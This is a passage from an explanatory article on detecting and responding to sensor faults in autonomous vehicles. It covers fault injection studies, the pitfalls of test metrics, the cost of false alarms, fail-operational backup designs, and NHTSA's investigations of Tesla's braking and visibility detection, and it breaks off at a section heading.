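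For cases like the deer that disappeared from the radar's view, Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that takes earlier detections into account. An object that has just left a sensor's field of view has probably not vanished, so the monitor could keep its alarm active until another sensor detects the object or the car has passed the spot. This would have worked in the simulation, because the radar had already detected the deer. It would not help with a pedestrian whom no sensor's software had detected.

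## How well do fault detectors perform, and can the test scores be trusted?

Many published fault detectors score above 95%, mostly on artificial faults that a program added to recordings from healthy sensors. Real sensor faults are too rare to collect easily. If a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, a car that drives eight hours a day would take more than three years, on average, to record one failure. Scores can fall by a third when the test faults differ from the training faults, and a false alarm rate that looks tiny in a paper can produce thousands of false alarms for every real fault on the road.

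### Making a fault on purpose

The simplest kind of fault injection is to edit a recording. For example, a program takes a healthy speed signal, picks a starting time, adds an error that grows by 0.1 metres per second every second, and stores the type, start and end of the fault with the data. This gives an exact label, which is hard to get for a real fault because nobody knows exactly when, say, a sensor mount began to slip.

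The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released has 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Faults that vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. The toolkit schedules faults in bursts of consecutive frames. A cracked lens keeps the same crack pattern throughout a burst, while a passing disturbance gets a new random pattern in every frame. Faults caused by ageing can worsen from mild to extreme.

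Some routines follow physical formulas. The fog routine reduces a lidar echo from distance r to a fraction exp(−2σr) of its strength, where σ describes how strongly the fog weakens light, and deletes all points beyond 3.912/σ. With σ = 0.04 per metre, an echo from 50 metres keeps about 2% of its strength and all points beyond 98 metres are deleted. Most of the other settings are the developers' estimates, and Possenti and colleagues have not yet compared the severity levels with measurements from worn sensors. They advise treating results as evidence of how sensitive a system is, not as safety figures, and say that detectors trained on synthetic faults still need to be checked on real degraded data.

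A recording also can't show what the fault would have done to the car, because the recorded motion stays the same when a fault is added. To find that out, researchers inject faults into a simulator in which the driving software controls the vehicle.

### Which faults are dangerous

*AVFI* (2019) presents an early tool of this kind, which corrupts the sensor inputs, neural networks, software or hardware of a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator. The tool then measures traffic violations per kilometre and the time from the fault to the first violation. That time sets a deadline for detection, because a detector that takes two seconds can't help prevent a collision that happens one second after the fault.

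Some of the same researchers then looked for the faults that matter most. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes their tool, DriveFI, which they tried on driving software from Nvidia and Baidu. They first injected 5,000 random faults over several weeks, flipping bits in the graphics processor or corrupting values such as the distance to an obstacle. None caused a hazard, defined as coming within a metre of the obstacle ahead or leaving the lane. The software recalculates its commands several times a second, so a single wrong value is usually replaced before it has much effect.

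They then compiled a list of 98,400 possible faults, made up of 41 types of wrong value at each of 2,400 moments. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days. DriveFI instead uses a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of linked quantities depend on one another, to predict how the car would be moving just after each fault. From that it calculates a safety margin:

margin = distance free of obstacles − stopping distance

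It selects the faults that reduce a positive margin to zero or below. In one example, the car is driving at 33.5 metres per second when another car cuts in, and the margin drops from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car crashes.

This search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults, of which 460 caused hazards in the simulator. The comparison with random injection is not quite fair, because the random tests also included other kinds of fault, such as the flipped bits, which were mostly harmless. If about one in 200 faults on the list is hazardous, 5,000 random draws from that list alone would probably have hit several.

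All 460 hazards occurred in 68 of 7,200 moments, fewer than 1%. Most test sets place their faults at random times, so a detector could miss every fault at the dangerous moments and its score would drop by less than a percentage point.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, looked for dangerous camera and lidar faults in Baidu's Apollo software. Their tool, FADE, runs each simulated traffic scenario with and without the fault, and counts a violation only if the car commits none without the fault. FADE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most harmful fault settings found so far, to find settings that bring the car closer to a collision or push it further from its fault-free path. The table shows the average number of violations per 100 scenarios.

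| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned on its mount | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted on its mount | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 for rain, 22.6 for snow | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

The most harmful camera fault, a broken lens, caused 34.2 violations, while mist on the lens caused 0.2. Even the mildest lidar fault, in which some scan lines fail, caused 51.

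These are worst cases, because the algorithm searches for harmful settings. They are also not crash rates, because a car that blocks other traffic or fails to reach its destination in time counts as a violation too. Still, a detector's average score gives a turned camera and a turned lidar equal weight, although missing a turned lidar is far more dangerous for this software.

Matos (2025), in *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, tested Autoware, another open-source driving system, in CARLA. Matos, Durães and Cunha (2025), in *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, published the work as a journal article. In each run, one sensor either stopped sending data or became very noisy at one of five points on a city route, and stayed that way. The car completed all 25 comparison runs with normal sensor noise. The 50 runs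 with faults ended as follows:

| Sensor | No data | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 runs out of time, without a collision |
| Gyroscope (rotation) | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane departure, 1 out of time |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation estimate | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

Matos repeated the noisy gyroscope test 25 more times. The car never completed the route and collided in 15 of the runs.

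Wrong data from the gyroscope were worse than no data, whereas losing the lidar data was worse than receiving wrong data. The camera was switched off because Autoware could not recognise traffic lights reliably, so the car had no other sensor for detecting obstacles once the lidar stopped. This loss of lidar data was the deadliest fault in the experiment and also the easiest to detect, because a timer that checks the age of the latest scan, like the one on the tunnel robot, would have detected it without a neural network. Matos did not test any detectors. Satellite positioning faults were harmless because Autoware located the car mainly by matching lidar scans to a map, a method that would work less well on an open motorway.

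Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, skipped the sensors and corrupted the perception results that the control software receives. They call these errors "hallucinations". In 18,356 simulations, a car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other cars had the right of way. Without injected errors, it collided in roughly 1% of runs. With them, the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high. The effect depended on the type of error:

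| Injected error | Collision odds compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| An approaching car is missing | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 times |
| Positions are rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 times |
| A car that does not exist appears | 2.23 times |
| Data arrive 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Distances are wrong by a constant percentage | 1.46 times, not statistically significant |

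These ratios probably understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In some runs, a single random draw at the start determined whether the program would inject an error. The probability was between 1% and 50%, so most of those runs contained none.

The car's average smallest distance from the other cars also fell, from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. This drop hardly depended on whether the probability of an error was 1% or 50%, so part of it may have another cause. The collision figures are more convincing because they varied strongly with that probability.

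### When the test resembles the training

A detector trained and tested on faults generated by the same program may learn to recognise traces of the program instead of the faults. Possenti and colleagues' lidar routines, for example, leave two data fields undefined in every point they add, so that researchers can tell the added points from real ones. A network that reads those fields could find the added points perfectly and learn nothing about lidar faults. A less obvious trace is the jump in the signal when a program adds a bias from one reading to the next. A network may learn to detect that jump, which is absent when a real bias develops over a month.

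Artificial noise can also be too simple. Matos used random noise that follows a bell curve, and notes that real errors often behave differently. Inertial sensor readings drift slowly, satellite positions in cities are occasionally very far off, and lidar in rain produces stray points or no points at all. A detector that recognises bell-curve noise may miss all of these errors.

The way researchers divide the data can make test scores just as misleading. Suppose they cut a recording into five-second windows, each starting 0.1 seconds after the last, and randomly assign 80% of the windows to training and 20% to testing. Each test window shares 98% of its readings with each of its two neighbours. The probability that both neighbours are in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so 96% of the test windows have a near copy in the training data, and a network can score well by memorising the training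 windows.

Splitting the data by drive before cutting it into windows avoids this. Safavi and colleagues split their data by city, but the same program generated their injected faults in all three cities. Testing on a different vehicle is stricter, because each car has its own sensor offsets and vibrations.

### One detector, three scores

Suppose a detector catches 95% of faulty windows and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones. Its scores depend on how many faulty windows the test set contains:

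| Share of faulty windows | Accuracy | Alarms that are real | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 49.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

The detector is the same in all three rows. Its accuracy rises as faults become rarer, although more than 99 in 100 alarms are false in the last row. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate in that row. The AUC would be the same in every row, because it compares faulty readings with healthy ones regardless of how many there are of each.

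Injected test sets are usually closer to the first row than the last. Safavi and colleagues' classifier reached 99.84% accuracy on a set with only about 300 healthy windows among 8,990. That is far too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, since these would produce on average 0.3 and 1.5 false alarms.

Reporting the share of faults caught and the number of false alarms per hour of healthy driving avoids scores that depend on the proportion of faults in the test data.

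### How random guessing can score 0.91

Faults usually last for many readings, and a detector may flag only some of those readings. Many studies of anomalies in time series score detectors with a rule called point-adjust, which counts every reading in a fault as detected if the detector flags at least one. The rationale is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator.

The rule makes long faults very easy to hit by chance. Suppose a test has 100,000 readings, including ten faults of 500 readings each, and a program ignores the data and raises an alarm on a random 1% of the readings. The probability that it hits a given fault at least once is

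1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

After the adjustment, the program is credited with detecting an average of 4,967 of the 5,000 faulty readings, with 950 false alarms. Its precision is 84%, its recall is 99% and its F1 score is 0.91. Without the adjustment, it would have detected about 50 faulty readings and had an F1 score of 0.02.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random scores could beat published neural detectors under this rule. The paper proposed applying the rule only if the detector has flagged at least a set share of the fault. With a share of 20%, the random program would need to raise 100 alarms within a fault and would typically raise five.

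Point-adjust scores also don't reflect detection delay. At ten readings a second, each fault in the example lasts 50 seconds, and a detector that raises its first alarm in the last second gets the same credit as one that reacts at once. That delay may be acceptable for a factory pump but not for a car.

Later benchmarks have tried to correct such problems. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos (2024) tuned 40 detectors under the same conditions and compared them on 1,070 time series that they had checked for labelling errors. Simpler methods, including purely statistical ones, often did better than elaborate neural networks. The data came from many fields, so this does not settle which method is best for vehicles, but it is a reason to compare every neural detector with a simple baseline.

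### 36,000 false alarms for one real fault

Suppose a detector checks one window of data every second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy windows, which would be an excellent test result. It checks 3,600 windows an hour, so it raises about 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a real fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, there are about 36,000 false alarms for each real fault.

Even if the detector caught every fault, the probability that a given alarm was real would still be only about 0.003%. To have no more false alarms than real ones, it could be wrong on only one healthy window in 36 million. The lidar misalignment detector FlowCalib misjudged 26% of correctly aligned samples, a false alarm rate 260 times as high as the one in this example.

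The usual remedy is to require several suspicious windows in a row. If false alarms occurred independently of one another, the probability of three in a row would be

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in a billion.

In 10,000 hours, this would produce 0.036 false alarms on average, or about one in 280,000 hours.

But false alarms are not independent, because a low sun or an unusual road surface can affect many windows in a row. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the probability of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 4,000. Requiring three windows then removes only three quarters of the false alarms instead of nearly all, and leaves about 9,000 per real fault. A laboratory test on short, varied clips will not show this, because it contains few long stretches of the same difficult conditions.

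The remedy also delays real alarms. Waiting for three one-second windows instead of one adds two seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres. The delay is longer if the detector misses any faulty windows, because each miss restarts the count. The table gives the average time to an alarm, assuming misses are independent.

| Share of faulty windows flagged | One window needed | Three in a row needed |
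|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| 90% | 1.1 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| 50% | 2 seconds | 14 seconds |

A detector for subtle faults is likely to be in the bottom row, where the remedy has the greatest drawback. Intermittent faults can be missed entirely, because a connection that drops out for two seconds at a time never fills three windows.

Requiring three suspicious windows out of the last five prevents a single miss from restarting the count, but it lets clustered false alarms through more easily. Another option is to respond in stages, mildly to the first suspicious window and more strongly if later windows are also suspicious.

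### Tests on real hardware and unfamiliar faults

Tian and colleagues checked some of their simulated results on a real car running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved or turned the lidar on its mount, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. For each fault, they took ten cases in which the simulated car had committed a violation and repeated them with the real car. They did this five times, using different cases each time. On average, the real car also committed the violation in 60% of the cases with a partly covered lens, 62% with confetti, 80% with a moved lidar, 82% with a turned lidar and 92% with the torch.

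Simulated faults therefore predict real problems fairly well, especially for lidar. However, the researchers did not test whether faults that were harmless in the simulator are also harmless on a road.

That experiment concerned the driving software. The closest equivalent for detectors is a study by Mallick and colleagues of faults created on a real radar. F1 scores fell by about a third or more when fault severity differed from the training data. The fault types stayed the same, so the study does not show how the networks would handle a new type.

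Researchers can measure how well a detector handles unknown faults by leaving one fault type out of the training data, testing on that type alone, and repeating this for each type. Few vehicle studies seem to do so. The camera-lidar alignment detector by Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues is a partial example. Its detection rate was about 5 to 10 percentage points lower for errors in the camera's internal settings, which were absent from its training, than for the misalignments it was built to catch. The drop is modest, probably because a wrong focal length and a turned sensor both leave the lidar points out of line with the edges in the image. A frozen image or a delayed signal would be a harder test of a detector trained only on noise and spikes.

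A fault detector's score can change little when only the vehicle changes. The radar-based method by Jin and colleagues did almost as well on their own car as on public recordings, but software had injected the same types of fault in both tests.

Drone researchers have better data in one respect, because some of their recordings show how an aircraft responded to a fault, and an edited signal would not. ALFA, a public dataset by Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2021), contains 47 autonomous flights of a fixed-wing drone with faults that the team triggered in the air. The engine lost all power in 23 flights, and the other 24 had seven types of control-surface fault, such as a stuck rudder.

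However, these faults are in the engine and control surfaces, while the sensors keep working. A detector that compares the drone's commands with its motion could use the same principle to find a broken gyroscope, but the recordings do not include the signal of a broken gyroscope. The faults are also sudden, so ALFA cannot be used to test whether a detector catches slow drifts, which are the hardest to detect.

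The dataset has about 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight after a fault. A detector that checked one window per second with a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise about four false alarms in the normal flight time. Detectors with rates ten times and a thousand times lower would both probably raise none, so the recordings are too short to show which of the two is better.

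## What must the vehicle do after a fault is detected, and how fast?

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle still has time to respond. The time available depends on the fault, the speed and the surroundings. The possible responses range from ignoring one sensor to stopping at the roadside, and the more drastic ones do more harm when the alarm is false.

### The time budget

In ISO 26262, the fault tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to the hazard it could cause. The vehicle must reach a safe state before this interval ends. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the standard divides the time needed to reach a safe state into detection, which includes confirming the fault, and reaction. The reaction starts with software choosing a response, before the brakes or steering can act.

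The interval can be very short. Suppose a positioning fault makes a car steer one degree off course at 30 metres per second. The car moves sideways at about 0.5 metres per second, so if its wheels are 0.8 metres from the lane line, it crosses the line after 1.5 seconds. At five degrees, it crosses after 0.3 seconds.

For faults that require a stop, it is easier to budget in metres, because the car slows down as it approaches the obstacle:

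stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Braking from 30 metres per second at a firm 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and 900/8 = 112.5 metres. Each second of detection latency adds 30 metres. With illustrative values for the other delays, the budget looks like this:

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fault | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Choosing a response | 0.2 s | 6 m |
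| Building up brake pressure | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Braking to a stop | 7.5 s | 112.5 m |
| Total | 9.0 s | 157.5 m |

If the detector waits for three suspicious one-second windows instead of one, the total rises to 217.5 metres.

### Seeing less far than the car needs to stop

Fog can degrade a camera's images and shorten the distance in which the car has to stop. Visibility in fog is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, while the limit for roads is 400 metres (Segonne and Duthon, 2023, *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*).

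In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) created a simulated driving dataset with three densities of fog. The table applies the braking formula to the visibility at each density, assuming that the car first sees a stationary obstacle at exactly that distance.

| Fog | Visibility | Braking from 30 m/s with no delay | Highest speed that allows a stop with a 1-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
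| Light | 165 m | stops with 52.5 m to spare | 32.5 m/s (117 km/h) |
| Moderate | 100 m | hits the obstacle at 10 m/s | 24.6 m/s (88 km/h) |
| Dense | 50 m | hits the obstacle at 22 m/s | 16.4 m/s (59 km/h) |

In light fog, the spare 52.5 metres allow 1.75 seconds in total for detecting the fault, deciding what to do and building brake pressure. The radar-based method of Jin and colleagues took 0.87 seconds on average to detect a fault on a real car, so it would use about half of that time. In moderate or dense fog, even an instant alarm comes too late if the car is still travelling at 30 metres per second when the obstacle appears, so the car has to slow down as soon as visibility falls.

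These figures may be optimistic, because a neural network can fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes well before the contrast falls to 5%. Radar has a longer range in fog because its waves are about 4 millimetres long, and fog droplets of at most 0.04 millimetres hardly weaken them. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data unchanged in their fog simulation and found that radar improved object detection at every fog density. Because they assumed that fog has no effect on radar, their results don't show how much a real radar would help.

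### From ignoring a sensor to stopping

A vehicle can respond to a fault in five main ways, and each needs some part of the vehicle to keep working.

| Response | Example | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the doubtful sensor | one of two satellite receivers reports poor accuracy | another source of the same information |
| Slow down | dirt or fog shortens the camera's view | steering, and sensing over the shorter distance |
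| Switch to a backup channel | a control computer crashes | a backup that the same fault has not affected |
| Hand over to a driver | a Level 3 car reaches the limit of its abilities | an available driver, and the system itself until the driver takes over |
| Reach a minimal risk condition | the vehicle loses its lidar and has no substitute | enough sensing, steering and braking to get there |

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a safe state that is usually a standstill. Stopping in the current lane is quickest but leaves the car in the path of traffic. Reaching a hard shoulder or an exit is usually safer, but the car has to drive for longer with a fault.

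Ignoring the faulty sensor disrupts driving least, but it reduces redundancy. If a car stops using one of its two satellite receivers, it can no longer compare the two, so it may also need a lower speed limit until a technician repairs the fault.

### Why a driverless car cannot simply switch off

A driver assistance system can respond to its own failure by switching off, because a person is already supervising. Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, call this behaviour fail-silent. If a driverless car switched off at 30 metres per second, nobody would steer during the 112.5 metres it needs to stop. A driverless car has to be fail-operational, meaning it can continue the driving task after a failure.

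The BMW system they studied has two channels, each able to drive the car. The normal channel runs on several computers, while the backup channel has its own sensors and one computer that plans and controls the driving. Both channels have brakes and steering. The engine has no backup, because losing drive power is safe in itself. The computers exchange status signals, and if one reports a failure or stops sending them, the others deactivate its channel and activate a working one. This has to happen within 200 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. The car then asks the driver to take over, and slows down if the driver does not respond.

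The backup only needs to work for a short time. If it fails once in 1,000 hours on average and the car needs 67 seconds to reach an exit one kilometre away at 15 metres per second, the chance that it fails on the way is about 1 in 54,000, compared with about 1 in 100 over ten more hours of driving.

This calculation assumes that the backup fails independently of the first fault, which is not true when fog blinds the sensors of both channels. Schmid and colleagues also assumed independence. They checked the switching logic by model checking, in which a program searches the states a system can reach for any that violate a requirement, and found failures that they say other analyses would have missed. Their analysis covered electrical and electronic failures, which a computer can often report by itself or reveal by going silent. A slowly drifting sensor does neither, so 200 milliseconds is not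 a realistic target for most of the neural detectors described so far.

### Handing over to a driver who is not watching

A Level 3 driver may be reading when the request to take over arrives, and must look up, work out what is happening, and take the wheel and pedals. If this takes five seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres. The light fog in the example allows only 1.75 seconds. The driver may also not know which sensor is wrong, and may at first brake or steer too hard. A sudden handover can therefore fail even if the driver responds as fast as possible. US investigators have also examined Tesla crashes in which the alert came too late to help.

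For this reason, the United Nations rules for Level 3 lane keeping don't rely on the driver alone. According to the text published by MarkLines, an automotive information service, the active system must manage all situations, including failures, and be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond. When the system asks the driver to take over, the car's built-in displays must also suspend anything unrelated to driving.

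Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted wider rules for automated driving, including driverless vehicles, on 24 June 2026. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a person as a fallback from those that do not. Systems that need one must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If the person is missing or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's counterpart to the minimal risk condition.

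Handing over therefore suits faults that leave plenty of time, such as a sensor that is slowly getting dirty.

### HALO: stopping a race car without spinning it

*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a safety system for a full-size driverless race car that competed in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a contest between university teams. The system monitors three kinds of fault: programs that crash or stall, data that are late or inaccurate, and unsafe behaviour caused by wrong decisions. The monitors use fixed rules and timers instead of deep learning because the team considers neural networks too opaque to guarantee safety.

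HALO can stop the car in two ways. An emergency stop locks the brakes and shuts off the engine, which can make a fast-moving car spin, so it is the last resort. A "graceful stop" sets the target speed to zero and lets the normal speed controller do the braking.

Each type of missing data has its own time limit. The car begins a graceful stop after 0.5 seconds without satellite positions, because at 40 metres per second it travels 20 metres in that time, the longest distance the team considered safe to drive on estimates alone. It keeps driving for up to 10 seconds without contact with the team's base station and up to 25 seconds, or a kilometre at the same speed, without signals from race control, because parts of the track have poor radio coverage and the car can still steer and brake.

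A graceful stop depends on several programs, any of which may have failed. If the monitor that requests the stop crashes, a second monitor sends the zero speed target itself. If the speed controller has crashed, the second monitor sends a moderate brake command directly. If the link to the brakes has failed too, the only option left is to shut off the engine. The two monitors also check each other.

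The team presents three episodes from its track recordings:

- The main position estimate became less certain, and its variance passed the limit of 0.1225 square metres, or 35 centimetres squared. HALO switched to the raw satellite positions, which were accurate but arrived 20 times a second instead of 100. The car slowed down to match.
- The program that selects the best position source crashed. After 0.5 seconds without a signal from it, a monitor took over its job. When the positioning program crashed as well, the car made a graceful stop.
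- While overtaking, the car sometimes failed to detect its opponent or wrongly placed it at a safe distance behind. HALO delayed the return to the racing line until enough recent measurements agreed that the gap was more than 30 metres.

These episodes show that the responses can work on a real car, but the team had too little track time to test systematically how often HALO would miss a fault or stop needlessly. Harder and colleagues acknowledge that the car will sometimes stop when it could safely continue, for example if it loses contact with race control while alone on the track. Stopping is riskier on a public road, where there is traffic behind the car.

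### Checking a command before the car obeys it

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a capable but unproven controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one when safety is at risk. The switch can prevent a collision but still leave the car in a position where it cannot continue.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that considers the whole trip. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead. It rejects the command if the car would come too close to another vehicle or the road edge, enter a forbidden area, or no longer be able to reach its required checkpoints and destination within its fuel budget. The car then stays in its lane and slows down.

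They tested the monitor in a simple highway simulator with deliberately faulty commands, using 108 runs per method:

| Method | Trips completed | Mission faults detected | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Collision and road-safety monitor (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that checks only the current state of the trip | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts the rest of the trip | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

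The monitor that checked only the current state detected many faults but often intervened too late to save the trip. Predicting ahead allowed intervention early enough to save more trips, and it took only 0.08 milliseconds per step.

Even so, more than a quarter of the trips failed. The faults were in the commands, not the sensors. The monitor relies on the car's position and surroundings to make its predictions, so a drifting position sensor could lead it to approve a bad command or reject a good one. The work is therefore better evidence for looking ahead when choosing a fallback than for coping with sensor faults.

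### Zoox's robot monitor

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has included a "robot monitor" for the whole vehicle in a commercial design. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* as an industrial example of a vehicle assessing its own health across hardware and software.

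According to Zoox's own safety report (2021), the monitor can respond to a degraded sensor by trying to clean it, slowing the vehicle or stopping it. Because the vehicle can normally drive in either direction, the monitor can also restrict it to the direction in which the faulty sensor matters least. Two motion computers with separate power supplies check each other, and either can steer and control the speed. Depending on the failure, the vehicle can continue with limited abilities, find a suitable place to stop or make an emergency stop.

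The company's report gives no detection rates, response times or false alarm rates, so it does not show how well the design works. Schubert and colleagues also found no public account of how companies choose the quantities that such monitors track. Their method for choosing them, developed with four prototype vehicles, does not set the thresholds for a response. They discussed in workshops how a vehicle should adapt its behaviour, but found no easy way to add this to the method.

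### What a false alarm costs

A response is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm from an unhandled fault and C the cost of the response, the vehicle should respond when

p > C / H.

Suppose an unhandled fault causes 1,000 units of harm, slowing down causes 1 and an emergency stop on a motorway causes 100. If either response would prevent all the harm from the fault, slowing down is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real is above 0.1%, and an emergency stop when it is above 10%. When faults are as rare as one in 10,000 hours, that probability can be below both thresholds after a single alarm from even a good detector, so the vehicle needs more evidence before it responds.

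A false alarm can also strand a driverless vehicle. If a fleet of 1,000 vehicles drives eight hours a day and each vehicle stops needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the fleet has eight needless stops a day. If each stop blocks a lane for 20 minutes, the daily total is 2 hours and 40 minutes. A cause that affects many vehicles at once, such as sudden fog, could make all the stops happen in the same hour.

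False warnings from a driver-assistance system can make the driver less attentive to real ones. Someone who drives an hour a day would wait 27 years, on average, for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours. At one false warning a week, that driver would have seen about 1,400 by then and would probably have stopped taking them seriously.

### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

A US investigation into driver assistance that braked with no apparent obstacle ahead shows how a regulator weighs needless braking, although it did not concern a sensor fault detector. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened it in February 2022, after 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022). It later covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The agency announced the closure on 2 July 2026, according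 to Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the investigation, counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 cars. A car on a fast road typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaint numbers are an imperfect measure because they also rose with publicity, including the opening of the investigation.

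NHTSA found no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard to be low. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

A rough calculation shows why the braking could be alarming without causing a crash. If a car loses 20 miles per hour (8.9 metres per second) and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by 8.9 × 1.5, or about 13 metres. At 30 metres per second, a driver who keeps a 1.5-second gap is 45 metres behind and still has 32 metres left. If the front car instead braked from 30 metres per second to a complete stop, the gap would shrink by 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres, leaving no space. A driverless car that made such a stop after a false alarm would have nobody on board to press the accelerator.

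## What happened when vehicles on the road missed a fault?

Missing a real problem can do more harm than reacting to an obstacle that is not there, as cars did in the unexpected-braking case. Public documents describe three cases of missed problems in detail: Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust; a Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke; and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

A monitor can miss a problem (no detection), raise the alarm too late for the car or driver to respond (late detection), or detect the problem but misidentify it (wrong diagnosis). A lower alarm threshold may help with misses and delays, but it doesn't correct a wrong diagnosis, which can make a car respond promptly in the wrong way.

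### Tesla's switch to cameras alone

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that detects the road ahead with cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021. It then developed a "degradation detection system" and installed it by software update in new and existing cars. The system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

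On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes, and Tesla reported this one seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA gives both dates but does not state that the report prompted the update.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that was fatal and another that injured someone.

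NHTSA first described the alleged defect as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, which made the degradation detector the subject of the investigation.

### Nine crashes in poor visibility

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles from model years 2016 to 2026. The agency typically completes this stage within 18 months, then either closes the case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

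By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA does not publish how many crashes involved missed detection and how many involved late detection. A driver can need several seconds to take over, and an alert just before impact leaves almost none of that time.

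The agency learned of some of the crashes only when it reviewed Tesla's responses. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. The perception software and the monitor that should have caught its weakness failed in the same crash, likely because the same glare or dust can impair the cameras both depend on.

Tesla judged that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier alert might not have prevented them. Tesla's analysis covers only crashes that the old version failed to prevent, so it doesn't show whether the update misses anything that the old version caught.

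NHTSA has concerns about both the original system and the updated version. In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

### What the regulator wants to know

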